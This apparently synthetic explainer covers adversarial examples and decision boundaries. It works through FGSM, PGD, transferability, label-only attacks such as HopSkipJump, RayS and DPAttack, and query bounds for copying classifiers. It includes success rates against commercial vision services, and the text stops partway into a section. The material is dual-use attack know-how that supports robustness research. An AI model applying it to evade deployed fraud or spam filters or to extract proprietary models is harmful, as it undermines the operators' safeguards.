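# Learning decision boundaries from limited black-box queries, and why adversarial examples transfer between models

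## Decision boundaries, black-box access and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its decision boundary is the set of points in the input space where its answer switches from one class to another. Anyone who has the classifier's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can compute roughly where the boundary lies near a given input. Companies that offer a classifier over the internet usually keep its parameters private, so outsiders see only its answers.

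Someone with only black-box access to a model can look for its decision boundary by sending inputs and seeing where the output changes, or can build a second model and study that instead. The second approach works because inputs altered to make one model err often make other models err too. Both approaches belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them.

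### A boundary in two dimensions

Take a classifier with two input numbers, $x = (x_1, x_2)$, and two classes, A and B. It computes a score for each class, and its label is the class with the higher score. If both scores are linear functions of the input, so is the difference between them. Say that the score of A minus the score of B is

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 12.$$

The label is A where $f$ is positive and B where it is negative, so the decision boundary is the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 12$. Moving along this line does not change $f$, so the weight vector $w = (3, 4)$ is perpendicular to the line. The direction of $w$ is called the boundary normal.

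At the point $(4, 2.5)$ the value of $f$ is 10. This is the margin: the lead of the winning class's score over its closest rival's. (Some authors use the word for the distance to the boundary.) A margin is not yet a distance, because doubling every weight and the constant would double the margin and leave the boundary where it was. Dividing by the length of $w$ removes this ambiguity. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the shortest step that reaches a linear boundary:

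$$r^* = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

In the example, $r^* = -\tfrac{10}{25}(3, 4) = (-1.2, -1.6)$. The step has length 2 and lands on the boundary at $(2.8, 0.9)$.

With more than two classes, the predicted class has a separate boundary with each other class. For a linear classifier, the distance to each boundary is the difference between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The nearest boundary may not be with the class that has the second-highest score, because a lower-scoring class can have a closer boundary if the gap between its score and the predicted class's score shrinks faster as the input moves.

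A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so its normal changes from point to point. At any smooth point on the boundary, the normal is the gradient of the score difference, which is the vector of its partial derivatives with respect to the inputs. The DeepFool algorithm replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. This greedy search isn't guaranteed to find the shortest route to the boundary, but in practice the steps it finds are very small.

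### Measuring a small change

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it, although its true class is unchanged. Two norms are standard for measuring the size of the change. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. An attacker's perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed under the chosen norm.

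The choice of norm matters even in two dimensions. Suppose the budget in the example is 1.5. Under the $\ell_2$ norm the attack fails, since the boundary is 2 away. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm the attacker can lower both coordinates by 1.5 at once, which reduces $f$ by $1.5 \times (3 + 4) = 10.5$, just enough to cross the boundary.

The gap widens with the number of inputs. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image consists of 150,528 numbers. Changing each by $\varepsilon$ gives an $\ell_\infty$ norm of $\varepsilon$ and an $\ell_2$ norm of about $388\varepsilon$.

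In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained adversarial examples by how small input changes add up in a linear score. If the score has $n$ weights of average size $m$, and the attacker shifts each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect grows with the number of inputs, while the change to each input stays tiny. Random noise moves the score much less because its contributions mostly cancel. With equal weights on 150,528 inputs, the aligned change moves the score about 388 times as far as a typical random change of the same size per input.

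### From one gradient step to many

A network has no single weight vector, but its loss has a gradient at every input. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is the quantity that training reduces; it is high when a model with parameters $\theta$ gives low probability to the true class $y$. Goodfellow and colleagues treated the loss as linear around $x$ and took the best step within an $\ell_\infty$ budget:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

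This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which requires one gradient computation. It is exact for a linear two-class model, and in the example above it gives the same diagonal step.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known demonstration, in which the image classifier GoogLeNet correctly labels a photograph as a panda but labels an altered copy a gibbon. Each pixel changed by at most 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed much larger changes, up to 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The error rate rose to 99.9% for a shallow linear classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network. People can still read digits altered by that much, so the correct labels stay the same.

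Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a crude method, as evidence that networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that premise. Many networks compute a function made of flat pieces, and the study traced those pieces along straight lines through the input space. Original images and their FGSM versions lay on different pieces, and the function bent more often along the FGSM direction than along random ones. These networks are therefore not strictly linear, but FGSM does not require them to be, because the loss only has to rise overall along the chosen direction.

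The bends do explain why one step is often not enough, since a gradient taken at $x$ may be out of date before the attacker has spent the whole budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ returns the result to the allowed region. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it clips each coordinate to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Attackers usually start from a random point inside the region and run the procedure several times.

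Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but at nearly the same loss. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. PGD remains the standard attack for testing defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

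These formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong class. A targeted attack must produce one chosen class, so the attacker lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the true one. Targeted attacks are usually harder because the nearest boundary may lead to another class.

### What the attacker can see

FGSM and PGD both need the gradient, so the attacker must know the model's parameters. The target model is the model under attack, and a query is one input sent to it together with the answer it returns. Attackers fall into four groups according to what they can obtain from the target model.

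| Access | What the target reveals | Where a direction of attack comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Full parameters | Architecture, weights and gradients | Direct computation of the gradient |
| Scores | A score or probability for each class, per query | Small differences between scores |
| Labels only | The top class, per query | Queries that land on either side of a boundary |
| No queries | Nothing | Another model |

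The first row is usually called white-box access. "Black-box" covers the other three, which differ a great deal. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "black-box" for attackers who have minimal knowledge of a system and may or may not be able to query it, and "gray-box" for those with partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, preferred to name attacks by the information they need: gradients, scores, only the final decision, or a substitute model.

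Scores are almost as good as gradients if the attacker can make enough queries. An attacker can estimate the gradient by changing each input number slightly, one at a time, and recording how the score changes. For the 224-by-224 image, this takes 150,529 queries per gradient, including one for the unaltered image, so practical attacks use estimates that need fewer queries. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) also distinguishes intermediate levels of access, where a service returns the top label with its score, or the scores of only the top few classes.

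Label-only access, also called the hard-label setting, removes this signal. At the point $(4, 2.5)$ in the two-dimensional example, every change shorter than 2 still returns A, so the attacker learns only that the change did not cross the boundary. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that attacks in this setting often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. Brendel and colleagues nevertheless argued that this setting is the realistic one, because deployed systems rarely expose their scores.

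An attacker who sends no queries still needs some information. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) assumes in its definition of this kind of attack that the attacker has the target's training data. The same attack may work less well with less suitable data.

### Three goals that need different amounts of information

An attacker who wants a single adversarial example for a single image needs to find only one point within the perturbation budget on the other side of the decision boundary. This task is local, so it requires no knowledge of the rest of the input space.

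Copying the target's answers on ordinary data is a larger task. Success is measured by fidelity, the probability that the copy and the target give the same label to an input drawn from a stated distribution. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish fidelity from accuracy, which is agreement with the true labels, because a faithful copy also repeats the target's mistakes.

The most demanding goal is to recover the boundary everywhere. Jagielski and colleagues call a copy functionally equivalent when its outputs match the target's on all inputs. If the target returns only labels, this means the copy has the same decision boundaries.

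A fidelity score measured on ordinary test images overstates how well a copied model matches its target on the inputs that matter for an attack. Jagielski and colleagues showed this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing in ten classes. They trained networks repeatedly on the same labelled data, varying only the random choices made in training, and measured how often their predictions agreed. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on adversarial examples made with FGSM, and 60.2% on random pixels. Even with the same starting weights and the same order of training data, agreement on adversarial examples reached only 73.6%. Training data evidently fix the boundary well near ordinary images and much more loosely elsewhere.

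### The discovery that adversarial examples transfer

Despite such disagreement, an adversarial example made for one model can also fool others, as Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that would give an image a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every sample they tried. They then fed the altered images to other networks.

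To test whether adversarial examples transfer between networks that share no training images, researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. They then used the first network to make adversarial versions of the test images and had the second classify them. With changes of about 0.06 per pixel (a root-mean-square average), the effect was weak, and the second network got 5.9% wrong, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged the changes to 0.1, the error rose to 43%, while random noise of that size produced only 2.7%.

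The jump has a simple geometric interpretation. The smallest change that fools the first network moves the input just past that network's decision boundary, so it won't fool a second network whose boundary is slightly further out. A larger change in the same direction crosses both boundaries.

Goodfellow and colleagues also reported that different models tend to misclassify adversarial examples in the same way. They generated adversarial examples on a deep network and tested them on a shallow linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same class 84.6% of the time. The researchers proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble one underlying linear classifier, though they did not claim that this explained every shared error.

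In this setting, the surrogate model is the one the attacker can fully inspect. The usual measure of success is the transfer rate. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) call it the "fooling rate" in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* and define it as $Q/P$, where $P$ is the number of adversarial examples that fool the surrogate and $Q$ is the number of those that also fool the target.

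Not every published figure follows this rule. In another MNIST test by Szegedy and colleagues, one linear classifier misclassified 11.7% of the adversarial examples generated using another. It already misclassified 10% of the unaltered images, so transfer may account for almost none of the 11.7%.

An attacker without the target's parameters can therefore query the target or attack a surrogate. Each query gives only one answer from the target, and a service may charge for queries, limit them or detect them. With a surrogate, the attacker can compute the gradient at any input and run PGD indefinitely. The resulting adversarial examples are useful only to the extent that the two models respond to the same changes, which researchers often gauge by gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two models' loss gradients at the same input. An attacker can also combine the two approaches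 by querying the target for labels and training the surrogate on them.

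## Finding and following a nearby boundary from labels alone

A label-only attack starts with the original image and a second input that the target model puts in another class. The second input can usually be random noise if the attack is untargeted, or an image of the chosen class if it is targeted. The attacker then looks for boundary points closer and closer to the original.

### Bisection

The straight line between the two inputs crosses the boundary at least once. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Each query halves the segment, so shrinking it from length $D$ to length $\tau$ takes about $\log_2(D/\tau)$ queries.

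In the earlier two-dimensional example, the target returns A at $(4, 2.5)$ and B at the origin, 4.72 away. The midpoint $(2, 1.25)$ returns B, so the boundary crosses the segment between that midpoint and $(4, 2.5)$. The next midpoint, $(3, 1.875)$, returns A. Thirteen queries locate the crossing to within 0.001. It lies near $(2.18, 1.36)$, which is 2.14 from $(4, 2.5)$, while the nearest point on the boundary is 2 away.

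In two dimensions, this arbitrary line came close to the shortest route, but in a large image it won't. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much random noise it takes to reach the boundary of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and found an average $\ell_2$ distance of about 49. Attacks that search for a better direction can reduce this to below 1.

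Each extra query doubles the precision, so high precision takes few queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) narrows the segment to $d^{-3/2}$ of its length, where $d$ is the number of input values. This takes 26 queries for a 224-by-224 colour image, which has $d = 150{,}528$.

If the line crosses the boundary several times, bisection finds only one of the crossings. If the target's answers are partly random, a single wrong answer can also send the search into a half that contains no crossing. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJump to such targets.

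In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) extended the method from images to tables that mix numbers and categories, such as the records used in fraud detection. Their attack changes a record until the label switches, bisects, and then moves one feature at a time back towards its original value for as long as the label stays wrong. They report success rates above 90%.

### Estimating the boundary normal

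Once the attacker has a boundary point $z$, small random moves away from it land on both sides of the boundary, and the labels show which way the boundary faces. The attacker draws $N$ vectors $u_i$ with independent standard Gaussian coordinates and queries $z + \delta u_i$ for a small radius $\delta$. The sign $s_i$ is $+1$ if the answer is adversarial and $-1$ if it is the original class. The estimate of the normal is the average of the signed vectors:

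$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i u_i.$$

Suppose that the boundary is flat near $z$, with a unit normal $n$ pointing to the adversarial side. Then $s_i$ is the sign of $n \cdot u_i$. Along $n$, each signed vector contributes $|n \cdot u_i|$, which is never negative and averages $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. In each of the other $d-1$ directions it contributes a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, because the label does not depend on those directions. Averaging cuts the variance to $1/N$, which leaves noise with a total squared length of about $d/N$. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is therefore about

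$$\cos(v, n) \approx \frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sqrt{2/\pi + d/N}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{2}\frac{d}{N}}}.$$

For the 224-by-224 image, 100 queries give a cosine of about 0.02 and 10,000 queries give 0.20. A cosine of 0.9 would take about a million queries. While $N$ is much smaller than $d$, the attacker needs four times as many queries to double the cosine.

A cosine of 0.02 between the estimated and true normals means an angle of almost 89°, but it is still about eight times the cosine for a typical random direction. Its usefulness depends on the geometry. Suppose the original image is 1 unit from a flat boundary, and the attacker has found a boundary point 10 units from the image. The attacker steps 10 units along the estimated normal, into the adversarial region, then bisects back towards the original. With a cosine of 0.20, the new boundary point is 4.8 units from the original. With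 a cosine of 0.02, it is 11.8 units away, farther than the point the attacker started from. Even the best step size for that cosine, about 2 units, only reduces the distance to 9.8.

### Curvature and the sampling radius

The cosine formula assumes that the boundary is flat wherever the samples fall and that $z$ lies exactly on it, but neither is quite true for a neural network.

Chen and colleagues put a limit on the error from curvature. Let $S$ be the score difference that equals zero on the boundary, and let $L$ bound how fast its gradient changes from place to place. If the attacker samples at distance $\delta$ from a boundary point, the expected estimate has a cosine with the true normal of at least

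$$1 - \frac{9L^2\delta^2 d^2}{8\,\|\nabla S\|_2^2}.$$

Using a smaller radius removes this error, but using more queries does not. The radius has to shrink in proportion to $1/d$ to keep the bound from worsening as $d$ grows.

A radius can also be too small. Bisection always leaves the point slightly off the boundary, and in $d$ dimensions a random step of length $\delta$ typically moves only $\delta/\sqrt{d}$ along the normal. If the point is much further than this from the boundary, nearly every sample gets the same label and the average is mostly noise. HopSkipJump balances the two errors by setting the radius to $D/d$, where $D$ is now the current distance to the original, and stopping the bisection at $D/d^{3/2}$. If one label still dominates, the attack reduces the noise by subtracting the mean of the signs from each sign before averaging.

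These settings require a target that accepts very fine changes. At a distance of 10, the radius for the 224-by-224 image is 0.000066, or less than 0.0000002 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. An 8-bit image file stores pixel values in steps of about 0.004, so it would round such changes away. An attacker who can submit only such files must sample at a larger radius and accept more error from curvature.

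### From a random walk to estimated normals

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues was the first label-only attack to work on large image classifiers, and it did not estimate the boundary's normal. It starts from an image that the target already misclassifies. At each step it makes a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original image constant, then a small move towards the original. It keeps the result if the target still misclassifies it. It adjusts the size of the sideways moves until about half of them stay adversarial, the share expected where the boundary is flat.

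On ResNet-50, the attack found changes about as small as those from gradient-based attacks, but it took an average of 1.2 million queries per image to converge. DeepFool, which uses gradients, ran the network forwards 7 times and computed 37 gradients. Making 1.2 million queries would take 11 hours at 1,800 requests a minute, the limit that Chen and colleagues reported for Google's image service in 2019. An attacker who only needs a barely visible change can stop much earlier.

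The Boundary Attack works even on models whose gradients are useless to an attacker. One proposed defence, defensive distillation, trains a network so that its loss gradient almost vanishes. In tests by Brendel and colleagues on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this defence stopped FGSM completely. The Boundary Attack still succeeded, with image changes about as large as those needed on undefended networks.

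The Boundary Attack makes little use of rejected moves, although their labels are as informative as those of accepted moves. HopSkipJump uses both to estimate the normal to the boundary. Each round bisects to the boundary, estimates the normal there and steps along it, halving the step until the point is adversarial. The first round uses 100 samples and round $t$ uses $100\sqrt{t}$, so the estimates improve as the attack gets closer to the original input. A budget of 1,000 queries is enough for about five rounds.

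Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the median $\ell_2$ distance from the original over 100 images.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9 | 9.8 | 87.5 | 72.0 |
| 5,000 | 32.0 | 2.3 | 82.9 | 38.8 |
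| 20,000 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 40.9 | 11.0 |

A distance of 9.8 is about six steps per pixel value on the 8-bit scale, and 0.8 is about half a step. Untargeted HopSkipJump matched the distances of targeted white-box attacks after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but targeted HopSkipJump did not match them within 25,000.

*Sign-OPT* (2019) minimises $g(v)$, the distance from the original to the boundary in direction $v$. Measuring $g(v)$ takes a whole bisection, but the attacker can test whether a slightly different direction is better with one query, by going the same distance in that direction and checking the label. If the result is adversarial, the boundary is closer that way. Averaging about 200 random directions, each signed according to its test result, gives an estimate of how to change $v$. The attack needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the best earlier method, when label-only attacks typically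 took more than 20,000 per image.

### Searching over signs

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, a strong attack usually changes almost every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down, as FGSM does, so the attacker only needs to choose $d$ signs. *RayS* (Jinghui Chen, 2020) searches over these signs directly. It starts with every sign positive, flips all the signs in one half of the image, and keeps the flip if the boundary is closer in the new direction. It then does the same with quarters, eighths and smaller blocks.

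RayS also showed that several defended models were less robust than published claims had suggested. Their accuracy was up to 28 percentage points lower under RayS than under PGD, even though RayS uses only labels.

Measuring the boundary distance for every candidate direction takes many queries. *ADBA* (2024) instead compares two directions by testing a point along each at the same radius. If only one point fools the target, the attack keeps that point's direction after just two queries. A refined version sets the radius at the median of the distribution of boundary distances, where a single comparison is likely to distinguish the two directions.

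These searches rely on improving the list bit by bit. Liu and colleagues analysed an attacker who instead draws whole lists of signs at random until one has a cosine of at least $\zeta$ with the loss gradient. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent random terms strays from its mean, each draw succeeds with probability at most

$$e^{-d\zeta^2/2}.$$

The number of draws therefore grows exponentially with $d$. For a 32-by-32 colour image ($d = 3{,}072$) and a cosine of 0.1, each draw has at most a 1 in 4.7 million chance of success. If the unknown constant in their theorem is set to 1, about 15 trillion draws are enough for an even chance of success. For the 224-by-224 image, the chance per draw is at most about $10^{-327}$.

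Averaging labels at a flat boundary gives the same cosine of 0.1 after about 50 queries for the small image and 2,400 for the large one. Each label improves the average a little, whereas random guessing tests each list as a whole, so a failed guess provides almost no information.

Block search also keeps the gains from earlier comparisons. If the target's score is linear, the effect of flipping one sign does not depend on the others, so the attacker can find the signs one at a time, in about $d$ comparisons instead of $2^d$ guesses. Neighbouring pixels often have gradients of the same sign, so one comparison can determine many signs at once. The attacker does not need every sign. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on a score-based attack in which the right signs for the largest 20–30% of gradient components gave success rates above 70%. They also prove that RayS approaches the true gradient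 signs, assuming the search nearly always picks one of the best available blocks.

The paper's own attack, DPAttack, starts from a better list of signs. Without using any queries, it generates noise with the same mix of spatial frequencies as the image and keeps only the signs. On ResNet-50, the average $\ell_\infty$ distance to the boundary in this direction was 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's starting direction. The search then flips the signs for groups of pixels that follow the pattern of the starting noise, instead of fixed blocks. The table gives untargeted success rates on 200 ImageNet images with $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

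| Query limit | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The HopSkipJump figures look too low. In their own test on a ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues reached a median $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so more than half of their images were within 0.05. The other three attacks share the same basic search, so the differences between them are more informative. Their results differ widely below 100 queries but are almost the same by 1,000.

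Liu and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks on commercial services. On Google Cloud Vision, DPAttack succeeded on every test image with an average of 19 queries, while ADBA succeeded on 53%. On Tencent's service, the success rates were 75% for DPAttack and 33% for ADBA.

Adversarial training slowed the attacks more than secrecy did. With 1,000 queries against adversarially trained networks, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of ImageNet images and 21.0% of CIFAR-10 images. RayS succeeded on 44.5% and 20.5%, so DPAttack's better starting point helped little.

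Targeted attacks have trouble finding a starting direction. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) took the signs of the difference between a reference image and the original, moved along that direction, and checked whether the target model returned the chosen class at any point. On ImageNet, this worked for 0.5% of directions when the reference came from another class and 10% when it came from the chosen class. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the rates were 21% and 39%. GuidedRay therefore generates many varied directions from images of the chosen class, tests each with one query, and refines a successful one with RayS's block search. At each of four query limits between 500 and 5,000, it had the highest success rate of the six attacks compared.

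### Searching in fewer dimensions

The number of queries needed for a given cosine is proportional to $d$, so an attacker can save queries by drawing the random vectors from a smaller space of $k$ dimensions. The labels then depend only on the part of the normal that lies in that space. If this part has length $\rho$, where the whole normal has length 1, the cosine with the true normal becomes

$$\cos(v, n) \approx \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{2}\frac{k}{N}}}.$$

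Smooth patterns that vary only on a 56-by-56 grid form a space of dimension $k = 9{,}408$, a sixteenth of the full dimension. If this space contains half of the normal's squared length ($\rho \approx 0.71$), 100 queries give a cosine of 0.058, nearly three times the value for the full space. A randomly chosen space of the same size would contain only about a sixteenth of the squared length, and the gain would disappear. Reducing the dimension therefore helps only if the space contains more of the normal's squared length than a random space of the same size would, so the attacker has to know something about the target in advance.

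The restriction also caps the cosine at $\rho$. In this example, the full space works better beyond about 207,000 queries per estimate. If the restricted space contains less of the normal, the full space becomes better at far fewer queries.

Low-frequency search assumes that smooth changes to an image move the target's scores more than fine-grained ones. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding noise to one frequency band at a time. Low-frequency noise generally raised the loss most, both on ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. DPAttack also assumes that the target is more sensitive to frequencies that are stronger in the image. For brightness, the correlation between sensitivity and frequency strength was 0.81 on the transformer but only 0.03 on ResNet-50. For colour, the correlations were above 0.88 on both models.

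The same study found evidence against smoothness. Among the 2% of pixel values with the largest gradients, runs of the same sign averaged about one pixel long in convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 and about two in transformers. A smooth pattern cannot match signs that change from one pixel to the next.

Tailoring the search to one target makes it less useful on others. When Liu and colleagues perturbed only the frequency band to which ResNet-50 was most sensitive, the success rate on ResNet-50 rose by 8.5 percentage points at 50 queries, but the rate on the transformer fell by 21 points. Other attacks take their prior information from a surrogate model's gradient.

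An autoencoder can also supply the smaller space. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and its decoder reconstructs the image from that code. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds random vectors to the latent code, decodes the results and averages the signed vectors as before. Because reconstructions are blurry, the attack takes the difference between the images decoded with and without the change to the code, adds it to the original image and submits the result.

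Khine and colleagues argue that this step expands the search from $k$ dimensions to as many as $2k$. Their proof covers differences between any two latent codes, but for a given image one code is fixed, so the possible changes still have at most $k$ dimensions. Adding the difference does keep most of the reconstruction error out of the final image.

The latent attack did much better than its rivals when queries were few. On ResNet-50, its average $\ell_2$ distance after 1,000 untargeted queries was 7.3, against 29.0 for HopSkipJump and 40.0 for Sign-OPT. (Distances are hard to compare between studies, since HopSkipJump's median was 23.9 in this test and 9.8 in the original one.) After 10,000 queries the latent attack still led on ResNet-50, at 2.4 against 4.7 for both rivals. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, it had fallen behind by then, at 3.1 against 2.6 for HopSkipJump and 2.3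 for Sign-OPT. On the vision transformer it also reached 3.1, while CGBA, which searches among low-frequency changes to the pixels, reached 1.7. A ceiling on the cosine would produce this pattern of fast early progress, then little improvement once the attacker has exhausted the smaller space.

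## How many queries learning theory requires

HopSkipJump and RayS show how many queries particular attacks use. Theorists instead study a task's query complexity, the fewest queries with which any method could complete it. This number depends heavily on the task. A successful attack may take only thousands of queries even when copying the same boundary would take more than anyone could send.

### Copying a linear boundary

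For example, a target might take a single input between 0 and 1 and return A below some threshold and B above it. Here $\varepsilon$ is the copy's error rate, the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the target, not the perturbation budget. Random labelled samples locate the threshold only to within the gap between the highest input labelled A and the lowest labelled B, so reaching an error rate of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ samples. Bisection takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 100 samples or 7 queries.

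*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) gives the corresponding results for a linear boundary with $d$ inputs. Learning from random samples to an error rate of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ labels, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Active learning, where the learner chooses which inputs to label, reduces this to the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ if the inputs follow a well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian. With constants dropped and logarithms to base 2, $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ give 100,000 random samples and about 6,600 chosen queries. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001 raises these to 10 million and about 13,300.

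Random sampling wastes more queries as the copy improves. A new label is informative only if the boundaries that fit all the earlier labels classify that input differently. Once those boundaries differ on only 1% of inputs, the earlier labels already determine the answer for about 99 out of 100 random samples. An active learner picks its inputs from the region where the boundaries still differ.

No method can do much better than $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries. Suppose the inputs are $d$-dimensional Gaussian and the boundary is flat and passes through the origin. Two such boundaries whose normals differ by an angle $\theta$ disagree on a share $\theta/\pi$ of inputs, so a copy that disagrees with the original on at most a share $\varepsilon$ must have a normal within an angle $\pi\varepsilon$ of the true one. The number of directions that all differ from one another by at least that angle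 grows roughly as $(1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$. Since $q$ yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most $2^q$ possibilities, $q$ must be at least about $(d-1)\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$.

The number of queries also depends on how the attacker uses the labels. The 100,000 random samples are enough only for a learner that looks for a boundary consistent with every label at once. Averaging signed random vectors around a boundary point, as HopSkipJump does, would need about 1.6 million queries to estimate the boundary's normal to within 1.8°, the angle that corresponds to a 1% error rate.

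Bisection along each coordinate axis takes close to the number of queries that active learning needs. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) describes a method of this kind that Lowd and Meek published in 2005. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the score at $(4, 2.5)$ is 10. Moving only $x_1$ reaches the boundary after a distance of 3.33, and moving only $x_2$ reaches it after 2.5. Each distance equals the score divided by that input's weight, so the weights are in the ratio $1/3.33$ to $1/2.5$, or 3 to 4. With 1,000 inputs and 13 queries per search, the method takes about 13,000 queries. Inputs with very small weights need separate treatment because moving along their axes reaches the boundary only at a large distance.

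Copying a linear model is therefore cheap. Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimated that most of the linear classifiers they tested would cost $0.09 to copy through Amazon's prediction service, which pays for about 900 queries at the price they list. If the service randomly changed some of its answers, the cost would rise to $3.65, or about 36,500 queries.

### Choosing from a pool and choosing freely

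Some active learners must choose from a fixed pool of unlabelled examples, while others can submit any input. Wang and Dughmi (2026) show in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* that this changes the number of labels needed even when the boundary is a straight line in two dimensions. A learner restricted to a pool needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels in the worst case, which is no better than random sampling, while a learner that can submit any point needs on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

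In one hard case, $n$ pool points lie on a convex curve such as a circle. A straight line can cut off any one of these points from the others. If the target line cuts off one point, querying any other point rules out only the point queried, so finding the one cut off can take about $n$ queries. If the learner can also query a point far outside the circle, that point is on the cut-off side of nearly half the candidate lines, so a single answer rules out about half of the candidates.

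Being able to choose queries does not help with every boundary. If the target returns B only on one short interval of a line, every query outside the interval returns A and gives the learner almost no information about where the interval is. The learner needs about $1/\varepsilon$ queries whether or not it chooses them.

Learning from a pool of unlabeled examples can take many labels when the inputs have many dimensions and one class is rare. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, studied Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions and a linear boundary that puts a share $p$ of them in the smaller class. With a pool of $m$ examples, reaching an error rate of $p/2$ takes at least on the order of $d/(p\log m)$ labels, up to further logarithmic factors. Two random inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so finding one member of the rare class helps little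 in finding the next. The learner has to find about $d$ of them, and each takes roughly $1/p$ labels to find. Only a pool whose size grows exponentially with a power of $d$ avoids the need for so many labels.

A learner who can submit any input needs on the order of $1/p$ queries to find the rare class, and then on the order of $d$ times a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ more. If the rare class makes up 1% of inputs, the search adds only about 100 queries. A learner who already has a few examples of the rare class can skip the search.

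Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that an attacker is best modeled as a learner who can query any input, since an online service will label even meaningless inputs that would baffle a human annotator. But Nelson and colleagues point out that someone attacking a spam filter must send actual emails and may not know how to write one with the desired features.

### What ordinary data leave undetermined

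These error rates measure how often the copy and the original disagree on inputs drawn from the data, so a copy can have zero error and still have the wrong boundary normal.

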